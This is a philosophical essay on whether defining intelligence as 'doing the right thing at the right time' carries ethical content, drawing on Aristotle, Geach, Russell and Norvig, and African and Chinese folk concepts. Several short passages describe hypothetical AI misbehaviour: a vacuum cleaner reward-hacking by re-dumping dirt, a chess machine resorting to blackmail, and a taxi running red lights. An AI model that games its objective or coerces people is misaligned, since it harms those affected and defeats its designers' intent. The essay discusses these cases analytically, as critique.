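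A critic might also object that Bryson chose her definition for its legal convenience, and in a sense she did. She says its simplicity is "extremely important" for law and regulation. By the hidden-values test, the definition favours keeping people answerable for their machines. This is a moral commitment of Bryson's, but something can meet her definition without having that commitment, as a thermostat does.

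### Can a definition that uses "right" stay neutral?

Bryson doesn't always use "right" in the weak sense. Later in the 2020 chapter, she writes, "What matters for human justice is that humans do the right things", and goes on to say that people should use AI lawfully. A reader who remembers the definition could easily conclude that acting justly is a form of intelligence. A company could also exploit the ambiguity by advertising its product as intelligent in Bryson's sense and letting customers think it was promising that the product behaves well. This ambiguity is a drawback in a definition meant to demystify the subject.

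Bryson would probably reply that the context makes her meaning clear, and that she can manage without the word "right". She and Theodorou do without it when they define intelligence as what allows an agent to "change its world in response to contexts, to opportunities and challenges", and they credit this wording to Romanes too. If Bryson regards the two wordings as the same definition, "right" can't add anything moral.

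The word "right" does add a requirement of success, however. A driver who panics on an icy bend, brakes hard and slides into a ditch has changed her world in response to a challenge. Only the wording with "right" excludes her response, because it was a bad one. A definition of intelligence can hardly do without some notion of success.

A harder objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as success, and their values will shape that decision. Bryson has a good answer for machines, which is that people choose what a thermostat or an automated caller should do, and they are responsible for that choice, as she wants them to be. Her answer doesn't cover plants, dogs or the trickster, because nobody designed them.

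The 2020 chapter comes closest to a general answer in its remark that intelligence shows when action is needed to "save a system from a threat or to empower it through an opportunity". This makes success depend on what benefits the system itself. It would explain how a plant can do the right thing without a designer, but it would also mean that at a quarter past four on Friday, the right thing for the pensioner was to hang up, while the right thing for the trickster was to keep her talking.

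## What can "right" mean in "the right thing at the right time"?

An action is right only by some standard of correctness, so the right action in a single telephone call can differ for each person on it. Bryson's definition doesn't name a standard, and there are at least six candidates. The trickster acts rightly by some of them and not by others, so whether he meets the definition depends on which standard the reader assumes.

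An animal is a useful second case because it can't think about any of these standards. The common cuckoo lays its egg in the nest of another species, such as the great reed warbler. *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks* describes how the cuckoo chick, still naked and blind, throws the host's eggs and hatchlings out of the nest, which rids it of harmful competition. The effort sets the chick back, but it can recover.

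### Six standards of correctness

An action can be right because it serves the agent's goal. The trickster wants the pensioner's savings and his call gets them, so in this sense he does the right thing. It is less clear whether the chick has a goal. On Tegmark's thin account of goals, it has the goal of emptying the nest, because that effect explains its shoving better than any cause an observer could easily point to. Someone who thinks that a creature must have some idea of what it is after to have a goal would probably say that a blind hatchling has no goal.

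An action can also be right because it helps the agent to survive and reproduce. Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, says that the ultimate goal of living creatures is to spread their genes, and that natural selection sets the criteria of success. By this standard, the chick does well. The trickster's fraud was right by the same standard if he uses the money to raise four children, but not if he has had a vasectomy and spends it on holidays, however skilfully he carried it out. That is a strange way to judge his intelligence, and it suggests that reproduction is a poor standard for people, who often want other things. Survival and reproduction can also conflict. A honeybee that stings a person usually dies, but it may save the hive, where its relatives breed.

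Engineers usually judge a machine by a measure its designer chose, such as the amount of dirt a vacuum cleaner picks up. Nobody designed the trickster or the chick, so this standard doesn't apply to them. It would apply to an automated caller whose maker scored it by the money it brought in, and that caller could score well by defrauding people.

Social norms, the rules a group expects its members to follow, give a different result. Most societies forbid fraud, so the call was wrong by their norms. But in a gang of fraudsters, a member who hung up out of pity might be the one breaking the rules. Norms don't apply to the chick, which can't learn them. They can also conflict with morality. Someone who hid runaway slaves acted well even if their society expected people to hand them over.

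Philosophers often say that the right action is the one the balance of reasons supports, where a reason is anything that counts for or against doing something. The money is a reason for the trickster to make the call. Philosophers disagree about whether the pensioner's loss is a reason for him not to make it, even if he cares nothing about her. The chick can't weigh one consideration against another, so it makes little sense to ask what its reasons support.

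Finally, "right" can mean morally right. By this standard the fraud was wrong, and the chick did nothing right or wrong. The deaths of the young warblers may be bad, but a newly hatched bird can't understand that, and nobody can reasonably blame it.

| Standard of correctness | The trickster's call | The chick's eviction of eggs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | Right | Right, if the chick has a goal |
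| Survival and reproduction | Depends on what he does with the money | Right |
| A designer's measure | No verdict, because he has no designer | No verdict, because it has no designer |
| Social norms | Wrong, except by the norms of a criminal group | Does not apply |
| The balance of reasons | Disputed | Does not apply |
| Morality | Wrong | Neither right nor wrong |

The chick does the right thing only in the sense that its action serves its goal, if it has one, and helps it survive and reproduce. Bryson counts plants and thermostats as intelligent, so she too needs a standard of "right" that applies to things with no norms, reasons or morals.

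### "The right thing" in a textbook on AI

Like Bryson, the computer scientists Russell and Norvig (1995) use the phrase in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, writing that a rational agent is "one that does the right thing". They immediately ask what this means. Their first approximation is that the right thing is whatever will bring the agent the most success, which leaves open how to judge success.

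*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter from a later edition of the textbook, fills this gap with a performance measure, a rule for scoring the sequence of states that the environment passes through. A designer typically chooses the measure to suit the task. The rational action is then the available action *a* with the highest value of

E[M | a, percepts, prior knowledge]

Here M is the score on the performance measure, E is its expected value, and the percepts are everything the agent has perceived so far. The six standards are, roughly, different ways of choosing M. For the trickster's goal, M could be the money that reaches his account, and for the cuckoo it could be the number of its surviving offspring.

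M measures the state of the world because an agent judged by its own opinion of its performance could get a perfect score by deluding itself. Russell and Norvig compare this to "sour grapes", as when someone who fails to win a Nobel Prize decides they never wanted one. A trickster who only imagined that the money had arrived would not have done the right thing, even by his own standard.

Bad luck doesn't count against an agent when the score is an expected one, as it is in Legg and Hutter's formula. In one of the chapter's examples, a man acts rationally when he crosses an empty street, even though a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and crushes him. Bryson's definition needs a similar allowance, since no agent has the capacity to do whatever will turn out best. The allowance doesn't excuse carelessness. Someone who crosses a busy road without looking has acted badly even if no lorry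 comes, because looking first was possible and had a better expected result.

A designer can easily choose the wrong measure. If a vacuum cleaner scores points for the dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, it can maximise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back on it and cleaning it again. Russell and Norvig suggest awarding points for a clean floor instead. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* uses the term "reward-hacking" for cases like this, in which an agent achieves its objective in an ingenious way that nobody intended. Dumping the dirt is the right thing to do by the designer's measure, even though it isn't what the designer wanted.

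Alex's study notes, *Russell Norvig Chapter 01*, quote a more recent edition in which Russell and Norvig say that the right thing is "defined by the objective that we provide to the agent". They call this the standard model and find it in economics and statistics as well as AI, but they think it is the wrong model for the long run. A chess machine whose only objective was to win, and which could act outside the board, might resort to blackmail, which would be the right thing for it to do under the standard model.

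Designers can add norms to the measure. Russell and Norvig's example measure for an automated taxi includes safety and obeying the law as well as profit. A taxi built this way would drive better, but only because a designer put safety into its objective. Another designer could leave safety out, and a taxi that ran red lights to save time might then be doing the right thing by that measure.

### How the two definitions become one

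Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, explicitly applies this reading of "right" to intelligence. He starts from the question "what is the right thing to do?" and takes his answer from Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and not ends. He concludes that an intelligent or rational action is one that can be expected to achieve the agent's objectives. He applies the same test to machines, which count as more intelligent the better their actions are likely to serve their objectives.

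Putting this together with Bryson's definition gives the following argument:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to do the right thing at the right time.
2. The right thing is whatever can be expected to achieve the agent's objective.
3. The right time is a time at which doing it can be expected to achieve that objective.
4. So intelligence is the capacity to do what can be expected to achieve the agent's objective, at a time when it can be expected to work.

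The conclusion is very close to Tegmark's definition but lacks his word "complex", so Bryson and Tegmark may still disagree about things as simple as mousetraps. But the right-action definition now matches the goal-achievement definition in every respect that could matter to ethics. Another textbook, also called *Artificial Intelligence*, combines the two ideas by judging an action against both the agent's circumstances and its goals.

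If "right" meant morally right, Bryson's definition would not collapse into Tegmark's. One might object that it would, because any standard can be rewritten as a goal, and doing the morally right thing is the same as achieving the goal of acting morally. The collapse would then be trivial and prove nothing about ethics. But Tegmark's definition counts the ability to achieve a great many other goals too, including robbing pensioners, while a moral version of Bryson's would count only the ability to act morally. The argument above therefore depends on its second premise, which Bryson's wording permits but doesn't require.

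Russell wants to replace the standard model with machines that are uncertain about their true objective and therefore defer more to people. A vacuum cleaner of this kind might check with its owner before dumping dirt on the carpet. That would make it safer, but it would not make "right" a moral word, because what counts as right would still depend on somebody's objectives.

### Does "thing" supply a standard?

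Perhaps ordinary English already determines what "the right thing" means. The philosopher Peter Geach thought that "good" takes its standard from the noun it modifies, and "right" may work the same way.

Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, distinguishes predicative adjectives from attributive ones. "Red" is predicative because "this is a red car" splits into "this is red" and "this is a car". If you could see that a distant object was red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes could see that it was a car, together you would know that it was a red car. You couldn't find out that it was a good car in this way. "Good" is attributive, like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, because "big flea" means big for a flea. To know what a good hygrometer is, you have to know what hygrometers are for.

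A standard that comes from a noun need not be moral. Geach points out that he can call a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat without commending him, and the trickster is good at his trade in the same sense. The standard also doesn't carry over from one noun to another. A tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke isn't necessarily a good human act. The trickster's call can therefore be both a good deception and a bad human act.

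"Right" does seem to behave like this in many phrases. The standard for "the right move" comes from chess, and the standard for "the right key" comes from the lock. But Bryson's noun is "thing", which Geach calls "too empty a word" to convey a standard of goodness unless the context provides one. He says the same of "event". His example is Caesar's murder, which was a bad thing to happen to a living organism but a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god. Geach thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the murder was simply a good or bad event.

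Bryson also describes intelligence as responding to opportunities and challenges, so "response" could be a better noun than "thing". This helps a little, because a response to a challenge succeeds if it overcomes the challenge. But the trickster's call was a challenge for the pensioner, and her hesitation was a challenge for him, so we still have to specify an agent and what counts as success for that agent. "Human act" would bring in a moral standard more directly, but it would exclude what a thermostat does.

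In *Geach on 'Good'*, Pigden denies that "good" and "bad" always depend on a noun. Many people think that a nuclear missile is simply bad, though it may be an excellent missile. Using a broader noun such as "artifact" doesn't remove the difficulty, because the word is either too general to set a standard, like "event", or sets a standard of efficiency, which the missile meets. Pigden proposes that to call something good is to say that it meets certain requirements, which can be conventional, selfish or moral. A man who hears that a rival is dead and exclaims "Good!" means that the news meets his own requirements. Danielsson, writing fifty years after Geach, rejects some of the objections to Geach's view.

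If Pigden's account also applies to "right", then "the right thing" can have a plain moral meaning, and a reader who reads Bryson's definition that way isn't misusing English. But the phrase can equally have a selfish meaning, and on either philosopher's account, something outside the phrase has to determine which standard applies.

Geach was also suspicious of the idea that there is always a right act for the occasion. It allows someone to decide that, all things considered, adultery is right on this occasion, so it is less strict than it sounds. Geach prefers Aristotle's view that there is no deliberating about when or with whom to commit adultery. If Geach is right, there is no morally right time to defraud a widow either, and Friday afternoon was the right time for the trickster only in that it suited his plan.

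### When observers disagree

If the phrase doesn't supply a standard, somebody has to choose one. Albus says that the goals and criteria of success lie outside the system, and that designers, programmers and operators typically set them for machines. These people may want different things. Suppose a programmer writes an automated caller to remind patients about hospital appointments, and the trickster adapts it to telephone pensioners. When it persuades a widow to hand over her savings, it does what its operator wants, though its programmer would hate the result. Albus doesn't say whose criteria should prevail.

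Even a designer working alone may have to make a choice that the task doesn't settle. Russell and Norvig imagine two vacuum cleaners that keep a floor equally clean on average. One does a mediocre job all the time, and the other cleans energetically but takes long breaks. They compare this choice to one between an economy where everyone lives in moderate poverty and an economy where some people have plenty while others are very poor, and they leave the answer to the reader. Choosing a performance measure can evidently be a moral decision, but the designer makes it.

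Disciplines also disagree about how to judge behaviour. According to *The roots of rationality*, psychologists and philosophers look at whether the reasoning behind a decision was appropriate, economists at whether choices are consistent, and biologists at whether behaviour increases fitness. If the childless trickster has stable preferences and acts on them, he meets the economists' standard but not the biologists'.

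More facts won't always resolve these disagreements. The pensioner was wrong about what the man on the telephone wanted, as her empty account showed. But she and the trickster could agree on every fact about the call and still disagree about whether it was the right thing to do, because they would be applying different standards.

One possible reply is that intelligence is always relative to a standard. The call was right by the trickster's goals and wrong by the bank's rules, and there is nothing more to dispute. This is consistent, but then calling someone "intelligent" is incomplete until the speaker names the standard, which people rarely do. Another reply is to judge by the agent's own goals, but that brings back Tegmark's definition. A moral realist could reply that at least one standard, morality, is correct whatever anyone thinks. Even if this is true, morality need not be the standard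 for intelligence, just as it isn't the standard for playing chess well.

### The dilemma, and a possible way out

Anyone who hopes to find ethics in the right-action definition therefore faces a dilemma. If "right" is non-moral, the definition has no ethical content. The trickster meets the definition when the standard is his own goal, so meeting it doesn't guarantee moral conduct. Nor does it guarantee any understanding of moral reasons, since a thermostat meets the definition when the standard is its designer's measure. Bryson's own examples indicate that she uses "right" in this non-moral sense. Choosing social norms as the standard would not add ethical content either, because people can conform perfectly to wicked norms.

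If "right" means morally right, the definition has ethical content, because only an agent capable of acting morally can meet it. But then thermostats, cuckoo chicks and chess computers aren't intelligent, and neither are most animals. A crow that works out how to reach food at the bottom of a tube hasn't done anything morally right. This would be an odd result for a definition that Bryson credits to a book called *Animal Intelligence*.

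The moral reading also seems to exclude skilled wrongdoers. If the trickster has an unused capacity for acting morally, he still counts as intelligent, but his skill in persuading the pensioner contributes nothing to that intelligence. The definition then no longer guarantees that intelligent agents will behave well, since they need only be able to.

A second trickster might plan just as cleverly but be unable to grasp moral reasons at all. On the moral reading, he isn't intelligent. Someone could accept this, but both tricksters have the same skill at planning, which is much of what people have in mind when they worry about intelligent criminals or machines.

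Defining "right" by the balance of reasons may solve this problem. "What there is most reason to do" isn't a specifically moral phrase, but moral reasons could be among the reasons it covers. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) distinguishes instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also reflect on the goal. Müller and Cannon argue that a human brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and revise it. Their distinction makes the balance of reasons an attractive option, because reflecting on a goal requires responding to reasons and is plausibly part of what people mean by human intelligence.

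If "right" means supported by the balance of reasons, whether the trickster's call was right depends on which reasons he has. If only his own aims give him reasons, the call was right as long as it served those aims best overall, and the definition is again equivalent to Tegmark's. If the pensioner's loss is also a reason and outweighs the trickster's gain, the call was wrong, and his skill at fraud doesn't count toward his intelligence, just as on the moral reading. Her loss could also be a reason that his needs sometimes outweigh. The call might then be right if he needed the money for his child's operation, but not if he wanted it for a cruise.

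This option still excludes most animals, because a cuckoo chick, for example, can't respond to reasons any more than it can act morally. It doesn't guarantee good conduct either, since a person can see that the balance of reasons is against an action and do it anyway. At most, it could guarantee some grasp of moral reasons, and only if a rational person has to treat somebody else's loss as a reason. Bryson's wording leaves open whether rationality requires this.

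## Are there concepts of intelligence that do include ethics?

"Right" in Bryson's definition need not have a moral meaning, but Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, a fourth-century BC work on how to live well, uses similar words in a plainly moral sense. Aristotle says that people can feel fear, anger or pity too much or too little (Book II, from 1106a25). A virtuous person feels them "at the right times", about the right things, toward the right people, with the right aim and in the right way.

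The trickster does well on some of these points. He was patient when the pensioner hesitated, and his manner and timing suited the moment. But his aim was to rob her, and for Aristotle good timing doesn't make up for a bad aim. Bryson's definition never mentions aims, though one could read all of this into her shorter phrase.

### Cleverness and practical wisdom

Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* describes cleverness as the ability to do whatever leads "towards the mark we have set before ourselves", and to hit it. Cleverness deserves praise if the mark is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the mark is bad.

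Aristotle's concept of cleverness is very close to Tegmark's definition of intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals. Both describe an ability and leave the goal open, so the trickster counts as clever under either. The main difference is that Aristotle doesn't require the goals to be complex. Tegmark also counts goals that an agent could achieve but never adopts, whereas Aristotle refers to goals that people have set for themselves.

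Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) requires cleverness but adds good ends. Aristotle argues that a wicked person can't have it:

1. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best to aim at.
2. Only a good person sees clearly what is best, because wickedness deceives people about it.
3. So a wicked person starts from a false premise, however well he reasons afterwards.
4. So nobody can be practically wise without being good.

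Most of the disagreement will be about step 2. The trickster's premise is that an easy life is best, no matter who suffers for it. Aristotle thinks this is false, and that the trickster's bad character prevents him from noticing. A sceptic could answer that there is no truth about what is best, so the trickster isn't deceived about anything and just wants different things than other people do. A moral realist, who accepts that there is such a truth, could still think that a wicked man might know it perfectly well and not care.

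Even if the argument succeeds, Aristotle doesn't derive ethics from cleverness. He writes that virtue "makes us aim at the right mark", while practical wisdom supplies the means of reaching it. He thought virtue comes from character, which people form largely through habit, and he rejected Socrates' view that the virtues are simply forms of knowledge. Like Tegmark, he thinks good goals need a source other than skill at reaching goals, but he also has a name for someone who has both good goals and the skill to reach them.

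Practical wisdom has ethical content. It passes the understanding test because a practically wise person sees what is worth doing. It also passes the conduct test because Aristotle says it requires the virtue that makes people choose well. Motives matter to him too, so someone who obeys a just law unwillingly does what a just person would do but isn't yet just.

Ordinary Greek usage was looser. Aristotle reports that people credited some animals with practical wisdom because they showed foresight about their own lives, and credited a man with it if he looked after his own interests. Neither use requires moral virtue. Aristotle narrowed the meaning of an existing word, much as Carnap's explications do, so he can't claim that his moral requirement was already part of what the word meant.

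### Turning Bryson's definition into practical wisdom

Aristotle also explains what it is to deliberate well, and here he comes closest to Bryson. Good deliberation has to be right in "the end, the manner, and the time", and he describes a way of failing at each:

- A clever bad man calculates correctly and gets what he set out to get, but what he gets is a great evil.
- Someone else reaches a good result by bad reasoning. A bank clerk might block the transfer of the pensioner's savings only because she has misread the date on the form.
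- A third person reasons well but too slowly, like a clerk who works out on Monday that Friday's transfer was a fraud.

Bryson's definition includes acting at the right time, and "the right thing" could include acting in the right way. But it doesn't specify what goal the action should serve, so to match Aristotle's concept it would first need a fixed standard of correctness. Aristotle's standard is the best that human action can achieve for human beings, and neither the agent's own goal nor a measure chosen by a designer can replace it.

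The agent would also have to understand that end and choose good acts for their own sake, which excludes thermostats and plants. "Capacity" would have to become something more like a settled habit. A practically wise person would be honest on the telephone, whereas the trickster may well have the capacity to be honest but doesn't use it.

Bryson's definition already includes one part of practical wisdom, the ability to recognise contexts and respond to them. Aristotle observes that young people can become good mathematicians but not practically wise, because practical wisdom takes experience of particular cases. For example, someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do better at improving people's health than someone who knows that light meat is healthy but not which meats are light.

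With the other changes, the definition would have ethical content. But Bryson could no longer use it, because she wanted a definition that covers thermostats and doesn't encourage anyone to treat a machine as a moral agent.

### What other languages put into the word

Perhaps English speakers separate cleverness from goodness more sharply than most people do. Psychologists have studied this by asking people in different countries what they mean by their nearest word for intelligence. Mpofu et al. (2011), in *Understanding Human Abilities in Sub-Saharan African Settings*, favour this approach over testing people on categories chosen in advance. Several of the results seem to show that intelligence includes responsibility or benevolence, but each needs checking separately.

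Robert Serpell's long study of Chewa speakers in rural Zambia gives the best evidence for a concept that combines intelligence and ethics. He followed 46 children and drew on the accounts of 61 adults, who described children they knew well and said which people had *nzelu*. *Intelligence and Schooling*, a review of his 1993 book, quotes his conclusion that nzelu is "a conflation of cognitive alacrity with social responsibility". The word roughly covers what English speakers call wisdom, cleverness and responsibility, and Serpell warns against equating it with the English "intelligence".

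According to Oppong (2020), in *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities*, this responsibility has two parts: attentiveness or obedience, and trustworthiness or cooperation. Trustworthiness is plainly a moral quality, but whether obedience is moral depends on who gives the orders. A nephew who dutifully posted the trickster's forged letters would be obedient, but he would also be helping to rob people. *Is non conformity weird* notes that folk concepts of intelligence in many cultures favour obedience and conformity in children, so some of what looks like ethics in these concepts may be conformity to social norms.

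When the children in Serpell's study had become young adults, they ranked *ulemu* (respectfulness and compassion) above nzelu. They evidently saw the two as distinct enough to compare. So nzelu includes some moral qualities, but not everything that Chewa speakers think a good person needs.

The Luo of western Kenya have a similar group of ideas. Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, worked in one village and found four main concepts:

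- *rieko*, which covers knowledge, skill and smartness;
- *luoro*, which covers respect, care for others, obedience and readiness to share;
- *paro*, the thinking needed to solve problems and to look after people;
- *winjo*, the ability to take in what people are saying or what is going on.

They illustrate the four concepts with a boy who wakes to find that his grandmother and the younger children have no food for the coming days. He cuts wood, burns it into charcoal, sells the charcoal in town at a good profit and gives his grandmother all the money. He shows paro by noticing the problem, winjo by working out a solution, luoro by caring about his family and rieko by successfully carrying out his plan.

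A boy who stole the charcoal from a neighbour might have shown just as much rieko. Statistical evidence gives some support for separating the qualities in this way. After the interviews, Grigorenko and colleagues had classmates, teachers and other adults rate 86 children on the Luo qualities. They used factor analysis, a technique for finding a few dimensions that underlie many overlapping ratings, and found two, cognitive competence and social and emotional competence. Only rieko and the cognitive dimension correlated with scores on Western ability tests and with marks in English and mathematics.

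So the villagers could tell a skilful child from a considerate one, even if they valued both. Factor analysis can't establish more than that, because the same pattern of ratings can have many different causes, as critics of IQ research have long complained. But rieko is also the general Luo word for intelligence, and nzelu likewise has a broad and a narrow meaning. A Luo speaker could say that the trickster lacks rieko in the broad sense but has plenty of it in the narrow one.

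Oppong searched for field studies of this kind published since 1990 and found only three that met his criteria. Two were the Chewa and Luo studies, and the third, of Ewe speakers in Togo, drew on interviews with 40 parents and 20 teachers. The interviewees distinguished the intelligence that gets a child through school, the intelligence needed for practical jobs such as making a fire, and the intelligence shown in behaving well. Good behaviour is a kind of intelligence on this view, but a child could presumably have either of the other kinds without it.

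Mallory Wober's 1970s research on the Baganda of Uganda is a weaker case. He asked people to place *obugezi*, the local word nearest to intelligence, on scales between opposite adjectives. Villagers rated it as slow rather than fast, while urban Baganda schoolteachers rated it as fast. The villagers' answer doesn't necessarily make their concept a moral one. Slowness suggests care, but an embezzler who spends six months planning is also slow and careful. The difference between the two groups also makes it risky to speak of a single "Baganda concept".

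In *Taiwanese Chinese People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, Yang and Sternberg (1997) asked people to describe an intelligent person, then asked people to rate the qualities on the resulting list. Ratings of how often intelligent people show each quality produced five factors: general cognitive ability, interpersonal intelligence, intrapersonal intelligence (roughly, understanding oneself), knowing when to assert one's intellect, and knowing when to play it down.

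This list doesn't include benevolence. The claim that Chinese ideas of intelligence include it comes from the two psychologists' separate review of Chinese philosophy. *Human abilities* summarises that review, saying that the Confucian tradition emphasises "benevolence" and doing what is right, while the Taoist tradition emphasises humility and freedom from conventional standards. The survey didn't find that Taiwanese people require an intelligent person to be kind, though a philosophical tradition can influence how people think.

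Interpersonal intelligence does not include ethics. The trickster has a great deal of it, and he used it to judge when to praise the pensioner's caution and when to wait. *Perspectives on early childhood development in China* reports that people from four places in mainland China mentioned emotional intelligence most often when they described an intelligent child under six. But emotional intelligence does not include ethics either, because it can help someone look after people or exploit them.

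The Mandarin term for artificial intelligence in Taiwan uses *zhihui*, which also means wisdom. A Taiwanese term for a smartphone uses the same word, so calling something *zhihui* doesn't necessarily imply that it has good character.

The closest match to Aristotle comes from a philosopher's study of proverbs and customs rather than a survey. Kwame Gyekye, whom Oppong quotes, analysed *nyansa*, the word for wisdom among the Akan of Ghana. *Nyansa* includes the ability to solve practical problems and succeed in life. But Gyekye writes that someone who cleverly deceives people should not count as wise, "however smart or knowledgeable he might be". He therefore accepts that a deceiver can be smart without being wise.

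### Sternberg keeps wisdom separate

The psychologist Robert Sternberg worked on both the Luo and the Taiwanese studies, so he knows how often people count social qualities as part of intelligence. His own theory still leaves ethics out. He defines successful intelligence as "the ability to achieve one's goals in life, given one's sociocultural context". People do this by making the most of their strengths and compensating for their weaknesses, and by adapting to their surroundings, changing them or finding better ones.

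Successful intelligence is similar to the goal-achievement definition, but it is measured by a person's own life goals. The trickster is good at talking and perhaps bad at getting up for a regular job, and he found work that suits both traits. As long as he stays free and gets the life he wants, he is successfully intelligent.

Sternberg makes ethics part of wisdom. In his 1998 balance theory, wise people use what they know to seek a common good. Values guide how they weigh their own interests against those of others and of wider things such as a community or the environment, in both the short and long term. The trickster is not wise by this definition, because he considers the pensioner's interests only as obstacles to his plans.

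In Sternberg's account, as in Aristotle's, skill serves good ends, but Aristotle asks what is best for a human being to do, while Sternberg asks what serves everyone's interests in balance. Balancing interests may not protect individuals. Suppose the trickster gave the widow's savings to a children's hospice that would otherwise close. He might claim to have served the common good, and a crude weighing of interests might support him, but many people would say that he still had no right to her money. Whether Sternberg's wisdom guarantees moral action therefore depends on whether "balance" protects people like her, and the values that are supposed to settle this are in dispute.

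His separation of intelligence from wisdom is still useful because it lets psychologists study how the two are related. Taiwanese people seem to make a similar distinction, since surveys there found different core components for each.

### Having values without guaranteeing ethics

Some critics think that every definition of intelligence includes ethics, even those that scientists present as neutral. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite several writers, including the philosopher Stephen Cave, who argue that anyone defining or measuring a thick concept will build ethical values into it. Researchers do this when they decide what the concept covers and how to measure it.

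Tests for human-level AI provide many examples. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar propose a "Modern Turing Test", in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should go into an average American home and make coffee. The first test rewards making money, and the second rewards physical work in a particular kind of kitchen. Another group of researchers set out only to give people a common language for comparing systems, but excluded physical tasks without explaining why. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard such choices as mistakes, but they want people to make them openly, and they want people beyond the staff of a few companies to take part.

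Choices like these can do great harm. Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, recounts how the American psychologist Henry Goddard used intelligence tests to declare three per cent of the population "feebleminded". Thirty-three states passed laws allowing doctors to sterilise people with that label, and doctors sterilised more than 60,000 men and women in mental institutions.

However, as with OpenAI's standard of economically valuable work, an agent can meet a definition without sharing the values behind it. The trickster might well pass the Modern Turing Test by spending $100,000 on telephones and accomplices to rob pensioners. Basing the definition on better values would not by itself prevent this. If a town assembly agreed that intelligence means skill at solving the town's problems, the definition would favour public service over profit, but an engineer who kept the water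 running while taking bribes could still meet it.

Cave and the other critics are right that defining intelligence is partly an ethical act, so people who define it are responsible for the effects of their definitions, as Goddard should have been. Practical wisdom differs from all these definitions because it requires the agent's own goals to be good.

### The case for and against a moralised concept

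Gatley judges concepts of intelligence by a method called conceptual engineering. She asks what a concept is for, whether that purpose is justified and whether the concept serves it well. She applies the method only to schools, but it is also a reasonable way to decide whether intelligence should include ethics.

For some purposes, a concept of intelligence probably should include ethics. A village choosing someone to look after its savings needs a person who can count and won't steal, and a word like nzelu covers both. Such a concept might also change what schools reward. Oppong points out that researchers usually validate intelligence tests against marks, income and career success, all of which benefit the individual, and ignore what people's abilities do for everyone else. He wants tests that include wisdom and social competence.

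Such tests would be hard to design. Oppong suggests giving people short stories about everyday decisions and asking what they would do. The trickster would score very well, since his work depends on knowing what a considerate person would say. Oppong also suggests ratings by classmates and neighbours. They would be harder to fool because they see how someone behaves over time, although the trickster may charm them too.

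The most obvious loss from including ethics in intelligence is a plain way to describe capable wrongdoers. If a detective is told that a trickster isn't intelligent because he robs widows, she still doesn't know how he chose his victim or whether he will manage it again. She needs another word for his ability, and Aristotle and Gyekye both kept such a word.

A combined concept also makes it unclear which part is missing. If a teacher tells a mother that her son is low in intelligence, and the word covers both reasoning and consideration, she doesn't know whether he needs help with fractions or has to stop hitting his sister. The word could also turn a learning difficulty into a moral accusation. The danger of judging both together is real. Gatley describes how Francis Galton, an early advocate of eugenics, wanted to breed people for moral character as well as intellect.

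Including ethics in intelligence would also hamper research. If honest behaviour raised a person's intelligence score, a finding that intelligent people are more honest would only reflect how the score was defined. People may tend to infer good character from cleverness, but experimenters can test that only if they measure the two separately.

Gatley considers a similarly drastic redefinition by the philosopher Catherine Malabou, who defines intelligence as a process that belongs to communities rather than individuals. Gatley agrees that this avoids the harm of ranking children, but objects that teachers could no longer use the concept to find children who need extra help. She proposes that schools stop using the word and assess what pupils can do at a particular time. A similar approach would work for ethics. People could say "clever" when they mean the ability to reach goals and "wise"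 when they also mean good ends, and avoid arguing about which to call "intelligence".

Aristotle would agree that the trickster is clever but bad, though he might find that description incomplete. In his view, the trickster has a bad character and is also wrong about what is worth having. If so, better reasoning should in principle be able to expose the mistake, and ethics might follow from being fully rational even though it doesn't follow from being clever.

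## Does instrumental rationality add any ethics?

Aristotle thinks the trickster reasons from a false premise about what is worth having. Most economists and psychologists who study rationality don't judge whether such premises are true. They study instrumental rationality, which means choosing effective means to one's goals, whatever they are. Few people object to being rational in this sense, so if it led to ethics, even a man who cared only about money would have a reason to be honest.

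### Clever people who reason badly

Rationality can add something to intelligence only if the two differ. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that they do, at least if intelligence is what IQ tests measure. In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) distinguish instrumental rationality from epistemic rationality (holding beliefs that fit the evidence) and say that common IQ tests assess neither.

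One of their examples is a puzzle by Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The answer is 5p. Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong, presumably because they didn't stop to check.

Other mistakes come from missing knowledge. Suppose one person in a thousand has a virus, and a test detects every case but gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among a thousand people there will be one true positive and about fifty false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of having the virus. When people are asked for this chance, their most common answer is 95 per cent.

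Stanovich and West report that scores on many reasoning tasks of this sort correlate with intelligence at only about .20 to .35. Squaring those correlations shows that the scores share between 4 and 12 per cent of their variation with intelligence. Myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own side, was almost unrelated to intelligence among the university students they studied.

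The true overlap is probably larger. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) tested 331 people and used a statistical method that separates ability from measurement error. They found a correlation of .54 between rationality and intelligence, which means the two share about 29 per cent of their variation. On these figures, most of the variation in rationality is still independent of intelligence. However, the study used only four rationality tests, and a common ability explained performance on some of them but not all.

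The psychologist Jonathan Baron, by contrast, counts rational thinking as part of intelligence. In *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, he takes intelligence to include any general trait that helps people achieve their rational goals, whatever those are. This is close to Tegmark's definition, so a gap between rationality and IQ does not imply a gap between rationality and the ability to accomplish complex goals.

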